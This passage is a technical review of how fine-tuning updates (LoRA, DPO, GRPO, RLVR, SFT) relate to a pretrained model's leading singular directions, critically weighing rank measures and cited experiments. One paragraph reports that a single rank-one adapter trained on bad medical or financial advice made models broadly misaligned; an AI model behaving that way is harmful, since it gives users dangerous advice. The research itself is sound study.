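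An update with an intrinsic dimension of 207 can have more than 207 singular directions, because P spreads each trainable number over all the weights. Changing one of these numbers adds a random-looking matrix, generally of full rank, to every layer. Such a matrix overlaps little with the leading pretrained directions. If a weight matrix has 1,024 input directions, only about 1% of a random update's squared size falls on the ten leading ones. An update can therefore have a low intrinsic dimension and still lie almost entirely outside the leading pretrained directions.

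*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) notes that these findings motivated LoRA. It also measures intrinsic dimension with LoRA instead of random projections, because large models are hard to train in random subspaces. The measured dimension then depends on the adapter's rank and how many matrices it modifies.

### Very small adapters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with an adapter called TinyLoRA:

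W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the r leading singular components of the pretrained matrix, and each Pᵢ is a fixed random r × r matrix. Only the numbers vᵢ are trainable, and layers can share them. The main experiments use r = 2, so the update can only recombine the two leading directions of each matrix.

Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts. Morris and colleagues suggest that a reward separates useful features of an answer from irrelevant ones, whereas SFT has to fit both.

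Part of the gain may come from format. In another set-up used by Morris and colleagues, the same model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training. But training 13 numbers in that set-up also raised its average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues think the model may already have the knowledge it needs and only have to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

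TinyLoRA shows that a model can learn a lot by reusing leading directions, but it does not show that doing so is conservative. Morris and colleagues tested only maths, did not build a matching adapter from weak directions for comparison, and based the reward on checkable answers rather than preferences.

Steering vectors are the smallest adapters trained with preference losses. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a DPO-style loss that trains a single vector to be added to a model's activations at one layer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used this loss to make Llama 3.1 models more or less relationship-seeking. For the 8B model, the vector has 4,096 numbers. One direction can therefore be enough to produce a specific preference, though ordinary preference tuning may not find a solution this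 simple.

### Effective rank and stable rank

To count the directions in an ordinary update, researchers summarise the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of ΔW. Two common summaries are

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ₁²

Effective rank and stable rank both equal k if k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. They diverge when an update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Suppose a rank-64 update has three singular values equal to 10 and 61 equal to 1. Its effective rank is 42.6 and its stable rank is 3.6. The weak directions hold 67% of the sum of the singular values but only 17% of the sum of their squares, so they raise the effective rank much more than the stable rank.

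The following two results are compatible because they use different measures of rank. Zhang and colleagues found a median effective rank of about 42 in rank-64 LoRA updates. Basu (2026), in *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, found an average stable rank of 3.6 in rank-128 updates. The three largest singular values that Zhang and colleagues give for their main run are 0.0170, 0.0069 and 0.0059, so the stable rank of that spectrum must lie between 1.3 and 8.6, whatever the other 61 values are.

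Basu trained four Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, on 2,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The stable rank of the updates was about 3 to 4 at every model size. Basu's comparison figure of 128 for a random adapter is too high, because it would require all the singular values to be equal. A random 128 × 512 matrix, the shape of one adapter factor in the smallest model, has a stable rank of about 57, and the product of two such factors has a lower stable rank.

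When adapters were trained on the preferred answers with plain language modeling, their top five directions overlapped with those of DPO adapters three to five times as much as expected by chance. Chance overlap for five directions in the 1B model's 2,048-dimensional space is only about 0.24%, so five times that is still only about 1.2%. Overlap between two adapters also does not show that either follows the leading directions of the pretrained weights.

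Basu also found that models with more of this overlap tended to move further from the base model (a correlation of 0.49) and to have smaller reward margins (−0.35). These correlations would favour the view that reuse amplifies changes, but they come from only five checkpoints, four of them from models of different sizes. Basu measured movement from the base model as the average log-probability ratio on fixed preferred answers, which can be negative and is not a true KL divergence.

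In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) tuned all the attention and feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B instead of using LoRA. The table gives each rank as a fraction of the maximum possible, averaged over the model's matrices.

| Matrix | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| DPO update | 0.810 | 0.053 |
| DPO update, labels swapped in half the pairs | 0.811 | 0.055 |
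| Update from text with shuffled words | 0.745 | 0.042 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.846 | 0.178 |
| Random matrix | 0.928 | 0.436 |

The DPO update's effective rank is only 13% below that of noise, but its stable rank is 88% below. In a matrix with 896 possible directions, a normalized stable rank of 0.053 would correspond to a stable rank of about 47. The figure of 3 to 4 from LoRA may therefore not hold for full fine-tuning, though the two experiments also used different models and data.

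A concentrated update doesn't show that the model has learned a preference. When half the labels were swapped, the model chose the preferred answer in 51% of held-out pairs, which is chance, compared with 65% after ordinary DPO. But the two updates had almost the same shape, and their leading directions overlapped about as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs. Training on text with shuffled words, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated update.

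### What the head and the tail of an update do

Zhang and colleagues split each rank-64 LoRA update into a head of the 16 strongest singular components and a tail of the 48 weakest, then tested the behavioural effects of each separately.

In the main run, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest singular value grew from 0.0014 at step 31 to 0.0170 at step 837. The effective rank fell from 43.57 to 41.48 by step 93 and ended at 42.03, so the smaller singular values persisted as the largest grew. The same pattern appeared in 12 further settings, which combined three models (Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B), two algorithms (DPO and GRPO) and two kinds of preference data (synthetic and benchmark-derived).

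The researchers then trained two DPO adapters on synthetic tasks with checkable answers. The "Direct" run had mostly short tasks, and the "Deliberate" run had more multi-step tasks. Because the head and tail add up exactly to the full update, the researchers could load either one by itself into the base model. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over two wordings of each task.

| Loaded into the base model | Tasks like those in training | Transfer tasks | Tasks that punish shortcuts |
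|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5 | 6.2 | 29.2 |
| Direct, full update | 22.8 | 5.3 | 50.0 |
| Direct, head only | 0.9 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Direct, tail only | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.9 |
| Deliberate, full update | 23.0 | 2.1 | 49.9 |
| Deliberate, head only | 4.3 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
| Deliberate, tail only | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head produces the main effect of tuning, because the head alone changes behaviour a great deal while the tail alone barely changes it. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar claim about reinforcement learning for reasoning, where the leading direction alone recovered the trained models' reasoning preferences.

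However, the head mostly moves the model away from its base without reproducing the fully tuned model. Across the six scores behind each row, the head-only model differs from the fully tuned one by an average of 20 points in the Direct run and 12 in the Deliberate run. The base model is closer, differing by 10 and 11 points respectively.

The tail must therefore matter when the head is present. Adding it to the base model changes the scores by less than one point on average, but adding it to its own head changes them by 20 or 12 points. When Zhang and colleagues swapped tails between the runs, each mixed adapter's scores differed from those of its head alone by only about 3 points, so a tail seems to work only with the head it was trained with. Strict scoring may exaggerate these interactions. An answer counts only if it follows a fixed marker, so a small change in format could sharply reduce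 accuracy.

Next, they restricted the update during training, keeping only its head or only its tail after every step. On tasks like those in training, head-only training reached 16% in the Direct run and 20% in the Deliberate run, compared with 28% and 33% for ordinary training. On transfer tasks, head-only training scored below the base model. Tail-only training left every average exactly at the base model's level.

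Zhang and colleagues infer that the head is not enough for learning and that the tail supports it. But the procedure itself may prevent learning. A direction that grows during tail-only training soon joins the 16 largest, and the next cut removes it. In head-only training, a new direction survives only if a single step makes it larger than one of the existing 16. TinyLoRA's success with 13 numbers suggests that repeated cutting restricts learning more than a small adapter does.

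They also propose that a coherent head requires coherent preferences. When they gave every prompt an answer pair from another prompt, accuracy fell below the base model's. But they did not measure the spectra of those updates, and Altaf's swapped-label experiment is evidence against their proposal.

These results all concern the head of the update. None of the experiments compares the head with the leading directions of the pretrained matrix, and the two may differ. A strong head outside those directions could even add new leading directions to the tuned matrix. The head's large effect therefore supports neither the view that reusing pretrained directions preserves behaviour nor the view that it amplifies changes.

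### Is DPO a single steering vector?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO amounts to adding one vector to the model's activations. As noted earlier, the log-probability gap between two next tokens is linear in the final hidden state h. If e⁺ and e⁻ are the two tokens' output vectors,

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h · (e⁺ − e⁻)

The quickest way to widen this gap is to move h along e⁺ − e⁻. If these differences point in similar directions for most preference pairs, training adds up the shared part and shifts h in roughly the same way for every prompt.

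Their main evidence comes from Llama 2 7B. They averaged the change that tuning made to the final hidden state over many prompts, and the changes for individual prompts mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with this average. The second singular value of the matrix of changes was less than a tenth of the first. Adding the preference direction to the base model's activations improved its alignment scores up to a point, and subtracting the average change from the tuned model's activations nearly restored the base model's behaviour.

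*MetaSteer* points out that the derivation has a gap because the vector e⁺ − e⁻ depends on the token pair. It might run from "Sure" to "Sorry" for one prompt and from "Lyon" to "Paris" for another. Nothing in the formula makes these directions similar. For whole answers, the formula is exact only at the first token where the two answers differ. After that, the model has read different text for each answer, so there are two hidden states instead of one. A common direction is therefore an empirical finding about particular data and doesn't follow from the DPO loss.

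The measurements are also consistent with an update that uses many directions. At a cosine of 0.94, about 12% of a shift's squared length lies outside the average direction. Since the second singular value is so small, that 12% must be spread across a dozen or more weak directions, which resembles the long tail of the weight updates. Because the final hidden state combines the effects of all the layers, a simple shift there could come from complicated changes in the weights.

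Basu's experiments provide a rough test of whether DPO needs only a constant shift. Bias terms add the same vector to a layer's output for every input, so training only the biases should work well if a constant shift is enough. Bias-only training lowered the DPO loss from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.660 after 800 steps, while LoRA lowered it to 0.487. A better learning rate might have narrowed the gap, but the result agrees with the earlier finding in *The Anatomy of Alignment* that one fixed vector captures only part of a preference dataset.

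Researchers also disagree about where in the network the change happens. Raina and colleagues found the near-one-dimensional pattern in layers 22 to 30 of Llama 2 7B, close to the output. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into the base model, one layer at a time, and found the largest effect around layer 8 of 16. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* likewise reports that intermediate layers work best for steering.

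These findings may be compatible, because the layer where an intervention works best isn't necessarily the layer whose weights changed most. Activations at layer 8 reflect the weight changes in every earlier layer. Chaudhury's evidence is also a weak guide to preference tuning. It comes from 80 answer pairs and one pair of models, and Chaudhury says the tuned model was produced by supervised fine-tuning. Four components of the activations reproduced nearly the full effect, but Chaudhury reports their share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another.

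### Why few directions do not guarantee a small change

Effective rank and stable rank do not depend on the size of an update. Multiplying ΔW by 10 leaves both unchanged but multiplies the KL by about 100, as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

Even at a fixed update size, using fewer directions does not reduce the expected off-target change. Suppose a model has 100 weight directions, one with an off-target curvature of 100 and the others with a curvature of 0.01. An update of length 0.1 spread evenly over all of them produces an off-target KL of about 0.005. An update of the same length produces a KL of 0.00005 in a single low-curvature direction and 0.5 in the high-curvature one. The average over all 100 single-direction updates is still about 0.005, but the KL of any one update depends more on which direction it uses.

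A rank-one update from narrow supervised fine-tuning can change a model's behavior broadly. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), earlier researchers made models broadly misaligned by training a single rank-one LoRA adapter on data such as bad medical or financial advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust this phenomenon is, uses a scaling factor α of 256 for its rank-one adapter and 64 for its rank-32 adapter. LoRA usually multiplies the update by α divided by the rank, which would give multipliers of 256 and 2, so a larger multiplier can compensate for having fewer directions.

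Some steering methods aim to move the model far from the reference model along few directions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trains steering vectors with a preference loss that does not penalise distance from the reference model. According to the paper, the reference model would usually give the desired behaviour low probability, so staying close to it would hinder the steering.

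Altaf provides the cleanest test because it changes an update's directions while keeping its size and singular values fixed. The test used the complete post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B, which includes more than preference tuning. The base model solved 59.5% of GSM8K problems, and the post-trained model solved 64.5% with its own chat format. When Altaf instead gave the base model an update with the same singular values but random directions, accuracy fell to 5.8%. The two updates are identical by every rank measure, so the difference must come from their directions.

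However, the random update harmed the base model's predictions of Wikipedia text less than the real update did. Perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, increased from 18.1 to 33.1 with the random update and to 50.1 with the real one.

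## Where trained updates land relative to the leading pretrained directions

Ordinary training can strengthen the leading pretrained directions or leave them alone. To find out which it does, researchers usually compare a matrix's leading singular vectors before and after tuning, and they usually find that the vectors have barely moved. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning reuses those directions, while Zhu and colleagues take it as a sign that tuning avoids them. The vectors would barely move in either case, so researchers need a different measurement to settle the question.

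### What rotation can detect

*GCPO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits each update into four parts, according to whether it acts on leading or trailing input directions of the pretrained matrix and writes to leading or trailing output directions. The table combines the two parts that pair leading with trailing directions. Its last column gives the average share of a random update's squared size that falls in each part, for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with eight leading directions.

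| Part of the update | Effect | Rotates the leading subspaces? | Share of a random update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading input to leading output | Reweights or recombines the leading directions | No | 0.0004% |
| Mixed | Connects leading directions with trailing ones | Yes | 0.39% |
| Trailing input to trailing output | Leaves the leading directions alone | No | 99.61% |

The two "No" entries hold unless the update changes the singular values so much that a trailing direction overtakes a leading one. The updates to the toy matrix in the first section include one example of each row. Strengthening (1, 1) is a purely leading update, strengthening (1, −1) is purely trailing, and only the mixed update rotated any directions.

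Low rotation therefore means that the mixed parts are small, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the update reuses the leading directions or lies elsewhere. Finding out requires comparing the leading-to-leading part's share of the update with its tiny share in a random update. An update can be almost entirely off-principal and still reuse the leading directions heavily. For example, if the leading-to-leading part held 1% of an update, that would be more than 2,000 times its chance level.

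### The case for reuse

Yu and colleagues compared the pretrained and fine-tuned weights of 14 image models and 18 language models. The language models were all tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The leading singular vectors stayed closely aligned in both groups, though less so in deeper layers and at lower ranks. The singular values barely changed, except in a few image models pretrained on paired images and text.

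Yu and colleagues also compared the update itself with the pretrained matrix, which bears more directly on reuse. Most updates were much smaller than the pretrained weights, which they give as the main reason the leading vectors barely changed. In some matrices, however, the update's largest singular value was about as large as the pretrained matrix's, and the leading vectors still hardly moved. In these matrices, the update's leading vectors closely matched the pretrained ones, so training had made a large change along a direction that was already dominant. These cases are the best evidence that unconstrained tuning can reuse leading directions.

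The update's vectors matched the pretrained ones mostly among the leading directions. At rank 100, their similarity stayed below 0.1. This comparison pairs vectors of equal rank, so it would not detect a match between the update's strongest direction and the pretrained matrix's fifth strongest.

The substitution tests from the first section are weaker evidence for reuse than they seem. Replacing a tuned model's leading vectors with the pretrained ones hardly changed its accuracy, so its accuracy did not depend on the small rotations that tuning had caused. But this substitution keeps the tuned model's lower-ranked components, and what the model learned could lie there. The result therefore also fits a model that learned its task without reusing the leading directions.

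Two further experiments show that the leading directions matter to a tuned model, but not that tuning changed them. Removing singular components largest first reduced accuracy immediately, while on some tasks the researchers could remove over 90% of the components smallest first with little effect. In a small image model, the leading vectors moved much more when training used randomly shuffled labels instead of true ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the vectors' stability depends on a meaningful task. However, the experiment did not hold the size of the update fixed, so the vectors may have moved more because fitting random labels takes larger weight changes.

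Yu and colleagues' tuning method can only reuse pretrained directions. It trains a 300 × 300 block of coefficients in each feed-forward matrix of the last two layers of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model. With 0.2% of the parameters trainable, it averaged 86.73 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Full fine-tuning averaged 88.25, and a method that trains only the bias terms averaged 86.20 with less than a third as many trainable parameters.

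This shows that reuse can be nearly sufficient, but not that the leading directions are special. The method adapts 300 of 768 directions, so "leading" here covers almost 40% of them. Training a block of 200 directions from the top, middle or bottom of the spectrum gave only modestly different accuracy. All of these performance tests used classifiers, so they are weak evidence about preference tuning.

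### The case for avoidance

Zhu and colleagues use three "gates" to explain where RLVR updates land. The KL gate keeps each step's change in the output distribution small. It applies even without a KL penalty, because common algorithms limit how far one step can change each token's probability. The geometry gate steers these small steps away from the principal directions and towards directions of low curvature. The precision gate is the bfloat16 rounding mentioned earlier, which hides the smallest changes.

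To connect the KL gate to rotation, they use a classical bound known as Wedin's theorem:

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

θ is the largest angle between the top-k subspaces before and after the update, ‖ΔW‖ is the update's largest singular value, and σₖ − σₖ₊₁ is the gap between the last leading singular value of W and the first trailing one. A small KL limits the size of the step, and a small step limits the rotation.

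In the toy matrix, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. The mixed update has a largest singular value of 0.14, so the bound allows a rotation of up to 4.1°, and the actual rotation is 4.0°. Strengthening either direction by 0.2 raises the bound to 5.7° but doesn't rotate the directions at all. The bound depends only on the update's size, not its location, so it supports the KL gate but not the geometry gate. The limit on step size is also loosest in low-curvature directions, which is where the geometry gate is supposed to send the updates.

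The case for the geometry gate therefore rests on experiments. Zhu and colleagues found less rotation and smaller changes in singular values after RLVR than after SFT. Five RLVR runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms, also changed many of the same weights. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

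*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two RL-tuned models are almost orthogonal in every layer, whereas SFT models converge along shared principal directions. Two runs can change the same entries by unrelated amounts, so this result is compatible with the earlier finding of overlap in which entries change, despite the apparent conflict. Such overlap is therefore poor evidence of a shared direction.

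### Principal weights and principal directions

Much of the evidence that updates avoid the leading pretrained directions concerns principal weights, the individual entries that are largest in a low-rank reconstruction of the weight matrix. Zhu and colleagues often count the top half of the entries as principal.

In the toy matrix, the rank-one reconstruction is 1.5 in all four positions, so every entry is equally principal. Strengthening the weak direction changes all four entries by 0.1 but leaves the leading direction unchanged. The mismatch is larger in real models, where half the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix span 8.4 million dimensions, while the part linking the 64 leading input directions to the 64 leading output directions has 64 × 64 = 4,096.

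Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR changed fewer principal weights, and more of the weights closest to zero, than chance would predict. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Qwen3-8B in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*. Of the weights that RLVR visibly changed, 73% were among the 30% with the smallest magnitudes, compared with 32% for SFT.

Rounding could produce much of this pattern. The bfloat16 format stores larger numbers in coarser steps, so a change of 0.0001 can show up in a weight of 0.01 but usually not in a weight of 0.1. Equal changes to every weight would therefore appear mostly in the small ones. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding would often hide changes to them.

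Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by excluding principal weights that were also small. The overlap between the updates and the remaining principal weights fell even further below chance. But those weights are larger on average, so rounding alone would produce the same fall. Zhu and colleagues argue that precision cannot be the whole explanation, since the optimiser keeps its internal values in 32-bit format. But those values are still rounded to bfloat16 before the comparison, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when the researchers raised the learning rate.

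The SFT figure is hard to interpret for a different reason. A result near chance was almost guaranteed because SFT visibly changed about 93% of all weights in Shen and colleagues' run. Any given 30% of the weights must then contain roughly 25% to 32% of those changes, whatever direction the update takes.

Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment they call causal evidence for the geometry gate. In two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated the value and output matrices of the attention heads so that the rotations cancelled, and in one of those layers they also reordered the heads. The model computed exactly the same function as before. In the altered layers, the weight positions that RLVR changed overlapped with those changed in an unaltered run no more than chance would predict, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high.

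The experiment shows that neither the architecture nor the training data fixes which positions change. But rotating a matrix also rotates its singular vectors. Under plain gradient descent, the update would rotate with them, so it would change different entries but keep the same relation to the leading directions. The overlap would therefore have collapsed whether the updates avoided the leading directions or followed them.

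### The DPO and SimPO checkpoints

The most relevant evidence for preference tuning comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared the DPO and SimPO versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with the original model. The leading subspaces had rotated only slightly, and the singular values were nearly identical. They conclude that preference tuning, like RLVR, mostly changes the weights outside the leading pretrained directions.

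The measurements support only the narrower conclusion that DPO and SimPO can leave the leading subspaces in place. A small update would leave them in place whatever its direction, and Meng and colleagues, who released models trained with these methods, attribute SimPO's small KL to a low learning rate. Zhu and colleagues also say that the changes avoid principal weights, but the maps they use to illustrate this come from agents trained with reinforcement learning, and the objection about rounding applies here too.

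Their theory also fits these two models less well than it fits RLVR. The proof for the KL gate assumes that each step uses answers from the current model, but DPO and SimPO train on a fixed dataset. SimPO also doesn't use a reference model to limit how far the trained model moves. If the DPO and SimPO models' spectra are as stable as those of RLVR models, the cause may be something the methods share, such as small steps or training against rejected answers.

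A useful control would be SFT on the preferred answers alone, from the same starting model and with an update of the same size. If SFT rotated the leading subspaces much more than preference tuning did, the rejected answers would be a likely reason for the difference. Zhu and colleagues compared the two checkpoints only with their starting model, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the rejected answers.

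### Whether SFT and RL rotate weights differently

Shen and colleagues measured rotation after three kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. In a representative layer, the angles rose above 10° for SFT, stayed below 0.5° for RLVR, and were about 1° for on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scores every token the trained model writes. The singular values changed by roughly one part in 1,000 for SFT, one in 10,000 for distillation and one in 100,000 for RLVR.

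Yu and colleagues called the vectors of their supervised models stable, which is consistent with a rotation of 10°. That angle corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.985, which counts as very stable on their scale. The disagreement between the two groups is partly about what to call a large rotation.

These runs show a gap between SFT and RLVR, but they differed in more than the type of training. SFT had ten times the peak learning rate and about five times as many steps, and it started from the pretrained model, while RLVR started from the finished SFT model. Under Wedin's theorem, larger updates permit more rotation. Distillation and RLVR had the same starting point and learning rate, but distillation moved the weights further and also rotated them more. Update size could therefore explain much of the ordering, and dividing each angle by the size of its update would make the comparison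 fairer.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* reports the opposite result for Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5 7B, trained on a card game that requires arithmetic, first with SFT and then with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The rotation curves for the two stages coincided. The angles rose from 25° to 30° at the start towards 90°, which the paper interprets as the leading vectors moving least and the trailing ones most.

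However, two unrelated matrices would produce almost the same curve, because the comparison used all the singular vectors instead of a leading subset. The plotted feed-forward matrix has 14,336 outputs and 4,096 inputs in the Llama model, so its left singular vectors span 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions. Under random-matrix theory, the smallest angle between two random subspaces of this size is about 25° and the largest is near 90°. For the model's key and value matrices, which reportedly follow the same trend, the smallest angle would be 30°.

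Fine-tuning is very unlikely to have made these matrices unrelated to their pretrained versions, since their singular values changed by at most about 0.005. A measurement error is more plausible, and the paper is an unfinished draft that still contains to-do notes. Principal angles are also sorted by size, so the first angle does not correspond to the first singular vector. The matching curves are therefore poor evidence that SFT and RL rotate weights in similar ways.

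The draft's other experiments point to a functional difference between the two. Imposing the SFT model's singular vectors on the RL-tuned Llama model lowered accuracy on a variant of the game with changed rules from 16.2% to 10.6%. In Qwen, accuracy fell only from 19.8% to 19.0%. Restoring the top-ranked pretrained vectors in the SFT models recovered much of the accuracy they had lost on the changed rules. This suggests that SFT had disturbed leading directions that mattered, at least in this one game.

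The paper also argues that rotation matters and changes in singular values do not. But almost any diffuse update would give that impression, because to first order an update changes the singular values only through the entries that map each pretrained input direction to its own output direction. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, those entries hold on average 1/4,096 of a random update's squared size. Nearly all the rest changes the singular vectors.

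### Subtracting the average reward

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the ingredient that separates SFT from RL. They trained rank-16 adapters on maths problems, using eight Llama and Qwen models and several learning rates, and moved from SFT to GRPO in steps:

1. SFT on reference answers.
2. SFT on correct answers written by the model itself.
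3. The same training with the group's average reward subtracted, so that wrong answers receive negative weight.
4. Full GRPO, with answers from the current model and limits on the size of each step.

In the first two settings, the effective rank of the update grew during training at intermediate learning rates. In the third, which subtracted the average, it fell at every learning rate. Neither replacing outside answers with the model's own nor training online changed these patterns much.

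Liu and colleagues also report that RL rotates singular subspaces faster than SFT at small learning rates. They track the singular vectors of the adapter, not those of the pretrained matrix, so this does not contradict the previous results. An adapter can keep changing direction while the much larger pretrained matrix hardly rotates.

They explain the effect with a simplified model in which each group consists of two answers to the same prompt. The answers respond similarly along pretrained directions (correlation ρₐ) and in opposite ways along newly useful directions (negative correlation ρₒ). Subtracting the group average keeps a fraction (1 − ρₐ²)/2 of the error signal along pretrained directions and (1 − ρₐρₒ)/2 of the signal that involves the new ones. With ρₐ = 0.8 and ρₒ = −0.5, these fractions are 0.18 and 0.70, because the subtraction cancels most of what the answers share.

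In this model, training with a baseline relies less on pretrained directions, even without the geometry gate. But the model assumes that the shared signal lies along pretrained directions. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much their real adapters overlapped with the leading directions of the pretrained weights, so that part of the explanation remains untested.

The mechanism matters here because DPO has a similar subtraction built in. Suppose a group contains one answer with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Their average is 0.5, so the answers receive weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and the resulting update is proportional to

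∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)

The DPO gradient for that pair points in the same direction. Without the subtraction, only the first term would remain, as in SFT on the preferred answer. If RL differs from SFT because of the baseline, DPO should resemble RL in this respect even when another model generated its data.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives some support for this. It attributes DPO's sparse updates partly to cancellation between preferred and rejected answers that share tokens. In models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in each pair's gradient difference were close to zero. It also finds that a small subset of the pairs accounts for most of the update. As with principal weights, though, an update that changes few entries can still span many directions or lie along the leading pretrained ones.

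As in the earlier two-direction example, cancellation would favour trailing directions only if the two answers' gradients agree along the leading ones. If they differ there, DPO could reinforce a leading direction.

### Measuring the overlap directly

The original LoRA paper contains an early measurement of where updates land. *LoRA* defines an amplification factor:

‖ΔW‖ / ‖UᵀWV‖

Here U and V hold the leading output and input directions of the update, and both norms are Frobenius. The denominator measures how strongly the pretrained matrix already responds along those directions. In the toy matrix, strengthening the weak direction by 0.2 gives a factor of 0.2, and strengthening the leading direction by the same amount gives 0.07.

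The rank-4 update was about 20 times as strong as the pretrained matrix along the same directions, and the rank-64 update was about twice as strong. An update along the leading directions could hardly reach a factor of 20, since it would have to be 20 times as large as the strongest part of the matrix. The paper concludes that LoRA amplifies directions that matter for the task but that the pretrained matrix does not emphasise.

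These adapters came from supervised training, so SFT doesn't always follow the leading directions. The factor is much lower at rank 64, so the result also depends on how many of an update's directions one includes.

Yang and colleagues measured the overlap at each training step. In GRPO, the trailing-to-trailing part made up an average of 93.8% of each step's squared size for Qwen3-8B and 97.7% for GLM4-9B. They consider this consistent with earlier findings that RL updates are off-principal.

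But a random step would also fall mostly outside the leading directions. With eight leading directions, the number used in the main experiments, a random step in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would have 99.6% of its squared size outside the leading subspaces. The Qwen steps overlapped with those subspaces far more than this chance level. With 128 leading directions, the figure for a random step would be 93.8%. The Qwen average would not be evidence that the steps avoid the leading directions in either case.

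The averages also obscure brief spikes in overlap to well above chance, mostly in the middle and upper layers. In the runs shown, longer or repeated spikes accompanied drops in validation accuracy and often preceded them. This is consistent with the concern that changing the leading directions is disruptive, but a correlation across a few runs cannot show whether the spikes caused the drops.

Other evidence suggests that gradients can pull updates towards the leading directions. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports that adapters started in trailing directions soon moved back into the leading subspace. This is plausible because a linear layer's gradient is a sum of products of output gradients and inputs, so its input directions come from the layer's inputs on the training data. Where those coincide with the leading directions of the weights, updates that follow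 the gradient will change the weights along those leading directions.

Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to DPO. To tell reuse from avoidance, researchers would need to report the leading-to-leading share of a DPO update separately from the mixed parts and compare it with chance for several values of k. A share well above chance would mean that DPO reuses the leading directions, one well below chance would mean that it avoids them, and one near chance would mean that it does neither.

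That share would still describe only the weights, and a direction with 1% of an update's squared length can produce half of its effect on the outputs, as in the two-direction model. A second test would remove the leading-to-leading part from the finished DPO update and measure how much of the preference gain remains. If most of the gain disappeared, the tuned model would depend on the reused directions even if they made up only a small share of the update.

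## What happens when training is forced into or out of the leading directions

Measurements of finished models cannot show whether it matters which directions or weights an update changes, because such updates usually also differ in size, data and training method. Several groups have therefore intervened by starting training in chosen directions, confining it to chosen weights or penalising movement along the leading directions. These experiments come closest to a causal test, but they all used supervised fine-tuning or RLVR rather than a preference loss, so none compares forgetting at the same preference gain.

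### Where the adapters start

PiSSA and MiLoRA are variants of LoRA that take their starting directions from the pretrained matrix W. All three methods train a rank-r product BA, but they start it differently:

1. Ordinary LoRA fills A with small random numbers and sets B to zero. The product is zero, so the model starts out identical to the base model. All of W stays frozen.
2. PiSSA computes the SVD of W and takes the r leading components. It sets B = UᵣΣᵣ^½ and A = Σᵣ^½Vᵣᵀ, so that BA equals those components. It then freezes the remainder, W − BA, and trains B and A.
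3. MiLoRA does the same with the r weakest components.

For the toy matrix from the first section, with r = 1, PiSSA trains the component with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) and freezes the component with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). MiLoRA does the reverse.

The starting directions do not confine the training, because B and A can turn as they change. But they do determine which parts of the gradient the first step follows. If G is the gradient with respect to the full matrix and η is the learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes the matrix by about

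−η (BBᵀG + GAᵀA)

The first term writes to the output directions in B, and the second reads from the input directions in A. The table shows how strongly this step follows each part of the gradient in the toy matrix, on a scale where full fine-tuning is 1. It includes a version of the OLoRA method that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use as a control in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026). This version uses the same directions as PiSSA but leaves out the singular values, so B = Uᵣ and A = Vᵣᵀ.

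| Start | Leading input to leading output | Mixed parts | Weak input to weak output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary LoRA (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PiSSA | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| OLoRA, SVD version | 2 | 1 | 0 |
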